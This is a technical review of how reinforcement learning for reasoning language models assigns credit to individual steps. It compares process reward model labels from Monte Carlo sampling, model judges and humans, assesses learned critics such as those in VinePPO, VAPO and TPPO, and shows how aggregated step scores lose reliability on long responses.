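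F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A PRM that approves every step scores 0% and 100%, for an F1 of 0. One that scores 4% and 95% has an F1 of 7.7. The benchmark measures whether a model can locate errors, so a score on it is weak evidence of whether the model can estimate the chance of success. Its solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps.

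A general language model can take the same test when prompted to check the solution step by step. A judge produces training labels in the same way. Because it assesses the step itself, it can reject a false claim even when the policy would easily recover from it, and accept a valid step that leads to a dead end. But the quality of its labels depends on how well it spots mistakes. Zheng and colleagues measured average F1 scores from 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B to 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini.

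Qwen2.5-72B, which researchers often use as a judge, scored 61.2, in the middle of that range, and had the typical weakness of missing errors. It passed at least 90% of error-free solutions in every problem set, but it located the error in only 63% of flawed GSM8K solutions and 37% of flawed Omni-MATH ones. It would therefore tend to label bad steps as correct, especially on hard problems. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics than any of these, so a judge today should miss fewer errors.

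A stronger judge helps less when the criterion is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for question answering with a search tool, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. The research team labelled 50 responses by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. A second audit measured agreement between QwQ-32B's labels and a frontier model's using kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The judge had to decide whether a reasoning step provided "new useful information", which is largely a matter of opinion. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate, but they are the steps that matter most in long chains of thought.

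### The Qwen team's comparison of the three sources

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared the sources of step labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They labelled 860,000 solutions written by Qwen models twice, once using eight continuations per step and the hard rule, and once using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge. They trained a third PRM on 264,000 samples from PRM800K. The table gives F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench and, in the last column, best-of-8 accuracy averaged over seven other benchmarks.

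| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data. They came only from MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on them also did best on the two Olympiad-level sets. Some of this advantage may come from the test, because ProcessBench tests whether a model finds the first error as a human annotator would mark it, and the human labels in PRM800K mark nearly the same thing.

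Monte Carlo labels worked best on GSM8K and much worse on hard problems. The Monte Carlo PRM approved 91% of the error-free solutions in GSM8K but only 41% of those in OlympiadBench. The arithmetic above predicts this drop, because a completer that rarely succeeds labels many correct steps "incorrect". A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's own data had the opposite problem. It approved 94% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7% of the flawed ones. Its average F1 was 28.9.

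The team then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the location of the first error. This left about 40% of the solutions, so at least one method was wrong about each of the rest. Training on these solutions gave about the same F1 as training on all of the judge's labels, and a much higher F1 than training on all of the Monte Carlo labels. A larger version of this procedure, which kept 1.5 million of 3 million samples, produced a 7-billion-parameter PRM with an average F1 of 73.5. That is well above the F1 of the PRM trained on human labels, so automatic labels can train a better PRM than human labels if there are enough of them and a capable judge filters them.

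The three sources rank in the opposite order on Best-of-8. Only one percentage point separates first from last, and all three PRMs scored below a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which got 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each test measures. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so a PRM isn't penalized for approving a flawed solution that ends correctly, and can lose accuracy by rejecting one. The PRM trained on PRM800K located the error in 38% of the ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer and a flawed step, compared with 4% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

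Their scoring experiments support this account. They normally ranked whole solutions by multiplying the step scores. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, using only the last step's score worked better, because each score predicts the final result and multiplying them counts the same information repeatedly. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest one worked better. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can tell which steps are right, and even weaker evidence that its scores would serve as credit in training.

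### Thresholds and selection

Zhang and colleagues tried every success threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance on both tests fell as the threshold rose. A fixed threshold above one success in eight can remove false positives by rejecting errors from which the completer sometimes recovers, but it also rejects most correct steps on problems the completer rarely solves.

Sun and colleagues used a relative threshold instead. They divide the success rate after the step by the success rate from the bare problem, and label the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. In the five-step example the starting rate was 0.5, so the false claim has a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and is labelled incorrect. A correct step on a very hard problem can be labelled correct with a success rate of 5% if the starting rate was also 5%. The valid step into a dead end is still labelled incorrect, with a ratio of 0.1/0.5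 = 0.2. Small success rates make the ratio unstable, so the team keeps sampling from the bare problem until it has more than ten successes. Their PRM, trained on 50,000 steps labelled this way, beat one trained on Math-Shepherd's much larger dataset in best-of-128 on MATH problems.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a PRM trained on a selected 10% of a dataset could match one trained on all of it. The dataset contained 565,000 responses to problems with images, labelled with sixteen continuations per step and the hard rule, under which only 3.6% of the steps counted as errors. The team compared two subsets, each a quarter of the data, with similar shares of error steps. The average success rate per step was 0.60 in one and 0.72 in the other. The subset with the higher rate trained a better PRM, probably because the other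 contained many "correct" steps from which only one or two continuations had succeeded. The team selected the 10% by favouring responses that mix errors with reliably correct steps.

Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which every label flips with probability η. If q is the true probability that a step is correct, the average squared size of the training gradient for a perfectly trained PRM is proportional to

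(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

Without noise, uncertain steps (q near 0.5) produce the largest gradients and obvious steps produce almost none. At η = 0.25 the first term vanishes, and the PRM responds as strongly to noise on an obvious step as to an informative label on an uncertain one. Real Monte Carlo errors are not symmetric flips, so the formula is more an illustration than a prediction, but it fits the finding that extra noisy data helped little.

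### Diagnosing and correcting the noise

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) estimated the location of the first error in ProcessBench solutions by Monte Carlo sampling and compared it with the human annotations. They used four models as completers, with eight continuations per step, and took the first step from which no continuation succeeded as the error location. They call an estimate that is too early underestimation and one that is too late overestimation. The estimated location was wrong in 51.8% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as completer and in 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B.

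The two errors occur on different questions. Ding and colleagues measured each model's "self-confidence" on a question, which is how often it answers correctly from scratch. Underestimation was concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, overestimation was concentrated on questions it usually solved, because it could repair mistakes on them and failed only after several had accumulated. When the labeled location of the error was wrong on these easier questions, it was usually only a few steps too late.

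SCAN turns this diagnosis into a labelling procedure:

1. The model answers each question 64 or 128 times, which gives its self-confidence.
2. Right-answer responses to high-confidence questions enter the training set as error-free without any further sampling. This saves 80 continuations for a ten-step response.
3. Wrong-answer responses to questions with enough self-confidence get eight continuations per step, up to the first step from which none succeeds.
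4. For the two steps before that point, the label is the success rate divided by the self-confidence, capped at 1. Earlier steps keep the label 1.

If the model solves a question 80% of the time and two of eight continuations from just before the apparent error succeed, the label at that point is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31. The hard rule would give 1. The lower label trains the PRM to account for the possibility that the true error is slightly earlier.

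On ProcessBench, this reduced the share of noisy samples from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model. Part of the reduction may come from easier questions instead of better labels, because SCAN leaves out questions that the completer rarely solves. A PRM trained on 101,000 SCAN samples labelled by a model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 56.8, about the same as with human labels. A PRM trained on 197,000 samples from three models reached 59.1.

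The paper's main reported gain, from 19.9 to 59.1, overstates the effect of denoising, because 19.9 is the base model's score when prompted to judge solutions, before any PRM training. A fairer comparison is between two PRMs, each trained on 100,000 samples filtered with QwQ-32B as judge. The PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels scored 52.5 and the one trained on SCAN's labels scored 60.8, a gain of about 8 points.

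Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. In the first, as described earlier, a language model reads the successful continuations and discounts those that retract the step. This raised label accuracy on the PRM800K test set from 61–67% to 67–71%, depending on the models.

The second stage deals with correct steps from which the completer failed. The team trains a PRM on the corrected labels and uses it to score the same steps. Where a score differs from the label by more than a set margin, the team replaces the label with the score, then trains a new PRM on the result. The margin shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. This improves the labels only if the PRM is right more often than they are when the two clearly disagree.

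Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. For example, the score for a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23 rose from 40 out of 100 with the PRM trained on ordinary labels to 89 with the final PRM. The score for a step that treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, fell from 89 to 43 after the first stage and 36 after the second.

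Both methods thus bring Monte Carlo labels up to the level of PRM800K on average, but the two denoised PRMs still wrongly flag errors in many correct solutions to hard problems. On the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, the PRM trained on human labels was right 87% of the time, the better SCAN model 48% and Xie and colleagues' final model 61%. If a training method used the denoised PRMs' scores as rewards, it would often penalise good steps on such problems. Neither team tested its PRM in reinforcement learning.

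SCAN also accepts every step of a right-answer response to a high-confidence question, so any error in such a response enters the data as a correct step. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding large judge models that explain where the error lies. Gan and colleagues also found limits to automatic labels in 2026. A PRM trained on automatically inferred pseudo-labels still got a very low F1 on ProcessBench, where real step annotations remained particularly important.

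### Replay noise in credit for single tokens

For single tokens, replaying itself adds errors. In the experiments by Matteson described earlier, identical replays disagreed on 9% to 23% of eligible estimates, and feeding the text back in added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. All replays of a token used the same random seeds, so this noise is in addition to the noise from sampling different continuations.

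These rates apply only to low-margin decision tokens, where the model's first choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as its second. Matteson tested at most five such tokens from each response. An estimate was eligible only if at least one replay gave the token nonzero credit. In one run with complete counts, 106 of 395 tested tokens met that condition. The rates would be much lower over all tokens, because the model's first choice is usually far more likely than its second. If eligibility depends only on the first replay, the text-based replay cannot add cases, and the extra disagreement shrinks to between 7 and 21 points.

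Using more continuations did not reliably reduce the extra disagreement. On the main model, it was 19 points with four continuations per choice, 25 with eight and 14 with sixteen, although the last figure comes from only ten problems. Complete reversals from positive to negative credit stayed at or below about 6% throughout. All runs used the same inference software and type of chip. Matteson also develops a tool for saving and restoring model states, and discloses this interest.

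Matteson also measured how much the replay affects which tokens have credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. When two replays were identical, 63% to 96% of the tokens selected in at least one were selected in both. When one of the replays fed the text back in, the overlap was 34% to 90%.

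## How well learned critics track value within a response

A critic learns from the outcomes of the policy's own responses, which training already collects, so it needs no step labels. But an outcome carries little information about individual steps, because every prefix of a response gets the same target.

In principle, the final outcome is a sound training target for a critic. The prediction with the lowest average squared error at a prefix is the average outcome of all responses that begin with it, which is the prefix's true value. But long prefixes rarely repeat, so the critic is usually trained on only one outcome for each and has to estimate the average from prefixes that look similar.

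Small changes in value also have hardly any effect on the critic's loss. If the true value is v and the critic predicts u, the expected squared error is

v(1 − v) + (u − v)²

The v(1 − v) term comes from the randomness of the outcome, and no critic can remove it. Suppose a step raises the value from 0.50 to 0.55 and the critic keeps predicting 0.50. Its expected squared error after the step is 0.2500, and predicting 0.55 would lower this to 0.2475, a reduction of 1%. Recognising hard problems reduces the error far more. If half the problems have a value of 0.9 and half a value of 0.1, a critic that can tell them apart has an error of 0.09, against 0.25 for one that always predicts 0.5. Training therefore pushes the critic much harder to distinguish between problems than to track the effect of individual steps.

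### Checking critics against sampled values

Kazemnejad and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how accurately critics predict value within a response. They estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations, with a standard error of at most about 0.03, and compared the critic's predictions with these estimates. Their main test used DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%, while estimates from nine continuations were correct 70% to 90% of the time.

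Nine continuations give only a coarse estimate of a prefix's value. When the true value is 0.5, the estimate can never be correct by this standard, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy must come mostly from prefixes whose value is close to 0 or 1, where almost all continuations end the same way. So the critic was often wrong even when the result was practically decided, giving high values to many prefixes that almost never led to the right answer and low values to many that almost always did.

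The critic did worse still at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did so about 20% of the time, the rate expected from random choice. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response, while the Monte Carlo estimates became more accurate there. The team suspects that the critic can rely on memorisation for the openings of responses, which resemble one another, but not for later steps, which are too varied.

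None of this showed up in explained variance, the usual check on a critic, which measures the share of the variation in values that the predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. Explained variance can be this high when values differ much more between problems than within responses. For example, suppose two problems have average values of 0.9 and 0.1, and the value moves up or down by 0.05 within each response. A critic that predicts each problem's average at every prefix explains 98% of the variance but cannot distinguish one step of a response from another.

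VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. It draws nine continuations from the start of each step, takes the change in success rate across the step as its advantage, and gives that advantage to every token in the step. In one response about the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that complete the square got +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six got zero. The estimates are noisy, though. In another response, two routine steps in adding fractions got −0.3 and +0.4, which could be chance with only nine continuations per estimate.

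Even so, the method trained better models than PPO on both MATH and GSM8K. On MATH, a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time, although each step took up to five times as long. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about a third of the steps and two thirds of the time. Accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

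Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's gain over PPO to better value estimates, since they kept PPO's other settings. But they ran PPO at λ=1, the best setting they found for it, where credit is the outcome minus the predicted value. VinePPO's credit is the one-step change in value, as in PPO at λ=0. The comparison therefore changed both the source of the values and how credit is computed from them. At λ=1, PPO did not rely on the critic's poor ranking of steps to decide which to reinforce.

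Critics have improved somewhat on newer models. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the ranking test with responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared a standard critic, which outputs a number directly, with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10.

| Candidate steps | Random choice | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
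| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The standard critic beats chance here, but it picks the wrong one of two steps 40% of the time. Shan and colleagues trained critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, and found that the average error hardly changed with size, though runs at the same size differed a lot. They argue that predicting success may require working out parts of the problem, which a network cannot do in a single pass however many parameters it has. The reasoning critic's error did fall with size.

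Knowing the mathematics is also not enough to estimate a policy's chance of success. GPT-5, when prompted for this estimate, had a mean squared error of 0.129, against 0.051 for the trained reasoning critic, which has only 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 had little information about what this particular policy could do.

In reinforcement learning, the reasoning critic brought average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for a standard critic and 50.2% for GRPO. The gain was small given how much better the critic was, and using this critic roughly doubled the compute per training step compared with ordinary PPO. Critics for larger policies may do better. *S3AC* (2026) gives an example in which the predictions of a pretrained critic for a 35-billion-parameter model rise when the response finds the candidate values and again when it settles the requested term. However,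 one example does not establish how often the critic gets such changes right.

### Bias and decay over long responses

Long reasoning causes problems for critics that do not appear with short MATH solutions. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems. With PPO's usual settings, responses got shorter and accuracy fell soon after training began. The team traced the failure to two errors in the critic.

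As is common, the critic began as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses at their last token, and it tends to give unfinished text a lower score. The critic's predictions therefore rose along the response regardless of its content. When λ is below 1, each predicted rise counts as credit for the tokens shortly before it. The team measured the most inflated advantages on early tokens, and the policy drifted towards short responses.

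Value pretraining stopped the collapse in length. Before reinforcement learning starts, the team freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their outcomes. They tried 50, 100, and 150 steps of pretraining, and 100 worked best, perhaps because the critic begins to overfit with more.

The other error is in the critic's training targets, which PPO implementations often compute with the same λ as the advantages. At λ=0.95, the target for an early prefix then consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, so the critic is trained on its own errors. Yuan and colleagues therefore use λ=1 for the critic's targets, which makes the actual outcome the target for every prefix, and keep a lower λ for the policy's advantages. They call this decoupled GAE.

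With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the AIME was 5.6% for ordinary PPO, 35.8% for GRPO and 41.9% for PPO with both remedies. The choice of λ for the policy mattered even with a repaired critic:

| λ for the policy's advantages | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

This seems to contradict the earlier evidence from DeepSeek and Open-Reasoner-Zero in favour of λ=1. The most likely explanation is that the critics differed in quality. Relying on a critic does harm when it starts out biased and is trained on decayed targets, but the predictions of one trained on real outcomes can remove more noise than they add bias.

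A fixed λ still treats short and long responses differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, also at ByteDance, made it depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

This gives 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.999 for one of 20,000. A token's credit is then roughly the critic's average prediction over the next 5% of the response, minus its current prediction. The outcome has a weight of about 14% for a token with a tenth of the response remaining, and practically none for a token at the midpoint. The formula smooths the critic's predictions over a longer stretch, but most credit still depends on those predictions.

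VAPO reached 60% on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for DAPO, a strong critic-free method derived from GRPO. Its accuracy fell to 11% without value pretraining, 33% without decoupled GAE, and 45% without the length-dependent λ. VAPO also includes four changes unrelated to the critic, and removing one of them, a looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens, lowered accuracy to 46%. The ten-point lead over DAPO therefore can't be attributed to the critic alone.

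Yuan and colleagues' method also had a lead over GRPO that was hard to reproduce. In Shan and colleagues' reinforcement learning comparison, the standard critic used that method, with pretraining, and ended only 0.2 points above GRPO. Neither ByteDance team compared its critic's predictions with sampled continuations. Their results show that a critic can become good enough to train with at λ below 1, but not how often it is right about a step.

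### The direction of value changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, used Qwen3-8B-Base to test how well a critic tracks value within a response. At five points during training, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems. They placed nine anchors in every response, at 10% intervals from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each anchor to estimate the success rate there. This came to about 5.9 million continuations over two training methods. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the estimated success rate between neighbouring anchors.

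The standard critic's predictions matched the sampled direction of change 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Random guessing would stay near 50%, so the decline below it suggests a systematic error, such as predictions that drift one way while true values drift the other. When one response wrongly gave x=0 as the only solution, the success rate dropped by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

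Even a perfect critic would not score 100% on this test, because a single failure among 128 continuations counts as a change, and the direction of such a small change is mostly chance. The team therefore repeated the test using only changes larger than one standard error. In the PPO run's later checkpoints, only about a third of the intervals met this threshold. In roughly half of all intervals at those checkpoints, the success rate did not change, which fits the finding that most steps have almost no advantage.

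### A critic that adds up log-odds

Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic around the way values change. Let V be the value of a prefix. Let p₁ be the probability of the next token among continuations that succeed, and p₀ its probability among those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the value after the token is

V′ = V·p₁ / (V·p₁ + (1 − V)·p₀)

Failure after the token has the probability 1 − V′ = (1 − V)·p₀ / (V·p₁ + (1 − V)·p₀). Dividing one by the other removes the shared denominator and gives the odds of success:

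V′/(1 − V′) = V/(1 − V) · p₁/p₀

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(p₁/p₀)

The log-odds of success after any prefix are the log-odds for the bare problem plus all the contributions so far. A token that is equally common in successes and failures adds zero. In the five-step example, the key idea raised the value from 0.5 to 0.8, and so the odds from 1 to 4. That step must therefore be four times as common among successes as among failures, and it adds log 4, or about 1.39. The false claim lowers the odds from 4 to 1/4 and adds −2.77, and its correction adds +2.77.

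A standard critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. The critic in TPPO, short for Tracking-Value PPO, instead outputs one number fᵢ per position, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ, which reverses the log-odds:

V̂ₜ = σ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ)

It trains on the same outcomes as before, without extra continuations or step labels. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. Each output affects every later prediction, so the signal for output i is the sum of the errors (V̂ₜ − R) from position i to the end, divided by the length of the response. The effect of the one-bit outcome now varies by position.

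The derivation holds for true values, but it does not guarantee that the learned outputs match the true ratios. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 can be written in this form, even a completely wrong one. An output of zero leaves the prediction unchanged, which suits responses in which most steps do not change the value. To keep its prediction steady, a standard critic has to produce the same number again from thousands of different prefixes. Defaulting to no change probably makes a steady value easier to learn, though the paper does not test that explanation.

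The effect on training was large. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with eight responses per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 23.1% |
| GRPO | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| TPPO | 41.6% | 45.9% |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 points on the smaller model and 8.4 on the larger. With a single response per problem, where GRPO cannot work, TPPO's lead was 7.5 points on Qwen3-8B-Base and 10.1 on Qwen3-4B. The lead averaged 7.0 points on coding tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model. On a small Llama model it was 3.6 points, and TPPO finished less than a point above GRPO. VAPO did no better than GRPO in these runs, which used much smaller models and shorter responses than ByteDance's did.

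### Better credit or a better baseline

These policy gains are surprisingly large given how poorly the new critic tracks changes in value. To compare the critics alone, Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained each critic on the same data. The standard critic with cross-entropy loss got the direction of change right 50.7% of the time, and TPPO's critic 52.7%. On changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%. A critic that gets the direction wrong nearly half the time can hardly assign credit to single steps.

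The main experiments used λ=1, which explains much of this. At that setting the critic is only a baseline and does not change the average gradient, so TPPO's critic could help mainly by making the updates less noisy. (Clipping and repeated updates on the same data mean that this does not hold exactly in PPO.)

Wang and colleagues stress that, within a response, the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ by the predicted change in value between them. If the critic gets the direction of that change wrong, it reverses the order of the two advantages. This holds for each sampled response, but at λ=1 the reversals cancel over many samples, because the critic's prediction at a prefix doesn't depend on which token comes next.

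Noise depends much more on the level of the predictions than on whether they move in the right direction. At λ=1, the average squared advantage at a prefix with true value v and prediction u is v(1 − v) + (u − v)², which is also the critic's average squared error. If the true value late in a response is 0.95, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a group baseline of 0.5, but 0.0475 with a critic that predicts 0.95. It stays about this low even if the critic gets the direction of every small movement around 0.95 wrong. The test of direction, however, gives a movement of 0.01 the same weight as a drop of 0.99.

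Other measurements in the paper fit this account. On AIME responses, TPPO's predictions were closer to the sampled values than PPO's at every position tested. TPPO's policy also had smaller gradients, and its token choices stayed varied for longer.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) show in *Le Critique* that a better baseline alone can improve training. They gave the critic information that the policy did not have, such as the correct answer or the solved grid of a Sudoku, and kept λ at 1. Since the policy's choice of token cannot affect this information, the average gradient stays the same. The informed critic gave the highest final reward in all four of their comparisons, which used a 4-billion-parameter model. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the extra information also improved the critic's explained variance the most, and smallest where explained variance improved least.

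Venkatraman and colleagues also mixed the group mean with the critic's prediction, starting from the group mean alone and shifting weight to the critic as it became more accurate. Training with the critic alone had gone worst on Sudoku, yet the mixture ended with more weight on the critic there than on any other task. They suspect that a poor critic early in training slows the policy in ways that compound later. If so, a modest difference between critics could grow during training. TPPO's lead over PPO likewise appeared early and lasted.

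To compare TPPO with PPO, Wang and colleagues checked whether the advantage R − V̂ had the same sign as a reference that uses the sampled value instead of V̂. TPPO scored 15 to 20 points higher than PPO from the second checkpoint on, but this probably isn't direct evidence of better credit. When V̂ lies strictly between 0 and 1, as it does in TPPO, the sign of R − V̂ depends only on whether the response was correct. The reference has the same sign unless all 128 continuations ended the same way as the response. In that case the reference is exactly zero, and the test counts any nonzero advantage as a disagreement.

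The score therefore depends mostly on how many prefixes have an undecided result, and each critic faced responses from its own policy. The paper's counts of intervals with any measured change give a rough idea of how many prefixes were undecided:

| Training step | TPPO's lead in share of intervals with any change | TPPO's lead in advantage sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
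| 200 | 13.8 points | 15.3 points |
| 300 | 14.8 points | 16.6 points |
| 400 | 19.8 points | 19.9 points |
| 500 | 18.9 points | 19.4 points |

The two columns are nearly the same. Most of the apparent gain in credit seems to occur because PPO's policy produces more responses whose result is already settled. Cosine similarity, which also takes the size of the advantages into account, improved less, by 0.05 to 0.12 over the same checkpoints.

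The new critic may partly be tracking length. Its average output per token was −0.00054, which adds up to about −2.2 over 4,000 tokens and would lower a value from 0.5 to 0.1. A critic could learn this drift because long responses fail more often, especially with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The drift would improve the baseline without separating good steps from bad ones.

The loss function also matters. A standard critic trained with cross-entropy did better than ordinary PPO but worse than TPPO, while TPPO's cumulative critic trained with squared error deteriorated early and did worse than either. *Start Classifying* (2026) changed only the loss of a standard critic, replacing squared error with classification over a range of possible values. Predictions became more accurate, advantages became less noisy and policies improved, but the paper cautions that this does not prove what caused the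 policies to improve.

### What the λ experiments settle

Wang and colleagues also trained the policy with λ at 0.95 and at 0, keeping λ at 1 for the critic's targets. They first trained the critic for 200 steps with the policy frozen. For λ=0, they divided each response into segments and gave every token in a segment the predicted change in value across that segment. TPPO did better than PPO at all three settings.

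The result at λ=0 is the best evidence that the new critic improves credit, because the policy there learns almost entirely from the predicted changes in value. TPPO's predicted changes must therefore contain more useful information than the standard critic's. A direction accuracy in the low fifties is consistent with this, since the critic may predict the few large changes correctly and miss the many small ones.

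But success at λ=0 does not explain the gains at λ=1, where the critic is used differently. Comparisons with PPO at each setting show that TPPO has the better critic, but not that its step credit is a better training signal than the outcome. To show that, TPPO at λ=0 would have to outperform TPPO at λ=1 with everything else equal, and the λ=0 runs also switched from tokens to segments. A useful further test would keep λ=1 and smooth the critic's predictions over several hundred tokens. If the gains remained, they would not depend on the value of single steps.

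The comparison of λ=1, 0.95 and 0 also skips the range just below 1, where a moderately accurate critic may be most useful. In an experiment with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues found that λ=0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than λ=1, both with an ordinary critic and with an informed one. At that setting, the outcome keeps about 40% of its weight at the first token of the longest responses.

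## Why step scores become less reliable as responses grow longer

A critic's errors enter training at every token, which makes their effects hard to isolate. A PRM's errors are easier to study when it is used only to choose among finished responses, because researchers can count how often the chosen answer is right. To compare the responses, they combine each one's step scores into a single number. A longer response has more scores to combine, any of which may be wrong.

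### From many scores to one

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps were, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole response is correct. The minimum is the score of the worst-rated step, while in the average, high scores can offset low ones. The geometric mean removes the effect of length from the product by taking its nth root, where n is the number of steps. Some researchers use only the last step's score.

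These rules can give different results. In an invented example, a sound response has 100 steps, each scored 0.98. A flawed response has ten steps, with a wrong step in the middle scored 0.2 and the rest scored 0.98.

| Rule | Sound, 100 steps | Flawed, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Geometric mean | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Last step | 0.98 | 0.98 |

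The product ranks the flawed response higher, because a hundred scores slightly below 1 lower it more than one low score does. The minimum avoids this but is very sensitive to false alarms. If the PRM wrongly gave one of the hundred sound steps a score of 0.1, the minimum would also rank the flawed response higher. The average would still be 0.97, but a real error would lower it just as little.

On short solutions, the choice of rule for combining step scores has had little effect on accuracy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and the paper notes that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules on sixteen responses per question from each of several models. For three of these models, the product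 and the minimum differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the average was 1.3 to 2.5 points below the minimum.

Two rules for combining step scores can reach similar accuracy while often choosing different responses. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) applied different rules to the same step scores for the same 32 responses per problem. With a PRM from the Qwen team, the product and the geometric mean picked different responses on 216 of 500 MATH problems but got 372 and 369 problems right.

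Zheng also deleted one step from a response, rescored it and put the shortened version back among the candidates. Across all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two benchmarks, this changed which response was selected more often when candidates were ranked by the product of their step scores than by the geometric mean. The average difference was 9.6 points. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1 from the product, so a response's score can rise even when its argument needs that step. With the Qwen PRM, the difference was only one or two points, which could be due to chance.

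### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose that a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and that one flag is enough to reject a response. If the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a sound response with T steps is

1 − 0.98ᵀ

If a process reward model (PRM) wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a fully correct response is 18% at 10 steps and 87% at 100. To keep that chance at 10% for a 100-step response, the PRM could wrongly flag only about one correct step in a thousand.

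A stricter standard for flagging a step would reduce false alarms but miss more real errors, and PRMs already miss many. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that several kinds of PRM often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, since even a wrong solution usually has many correct steps before its first error. In PRM800K, only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

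In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a PRM that scores one step wrongly may score the next wrongly for the same reason. The table shows how the chance of rejecting a sound response changes when errors cluster but the average false-alarm rate stays at 2%.

| Pattern of false alarms | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 87% |
| Blocks of five neighbouring steps share one verdict | 4% | 33% |
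| A fifth of responses have an unfamiliar style and a 10% rate, the rest have none | 13% | 20% |
| Every step is flagged in 2% of responses, none in the rest | 2% | 2% |

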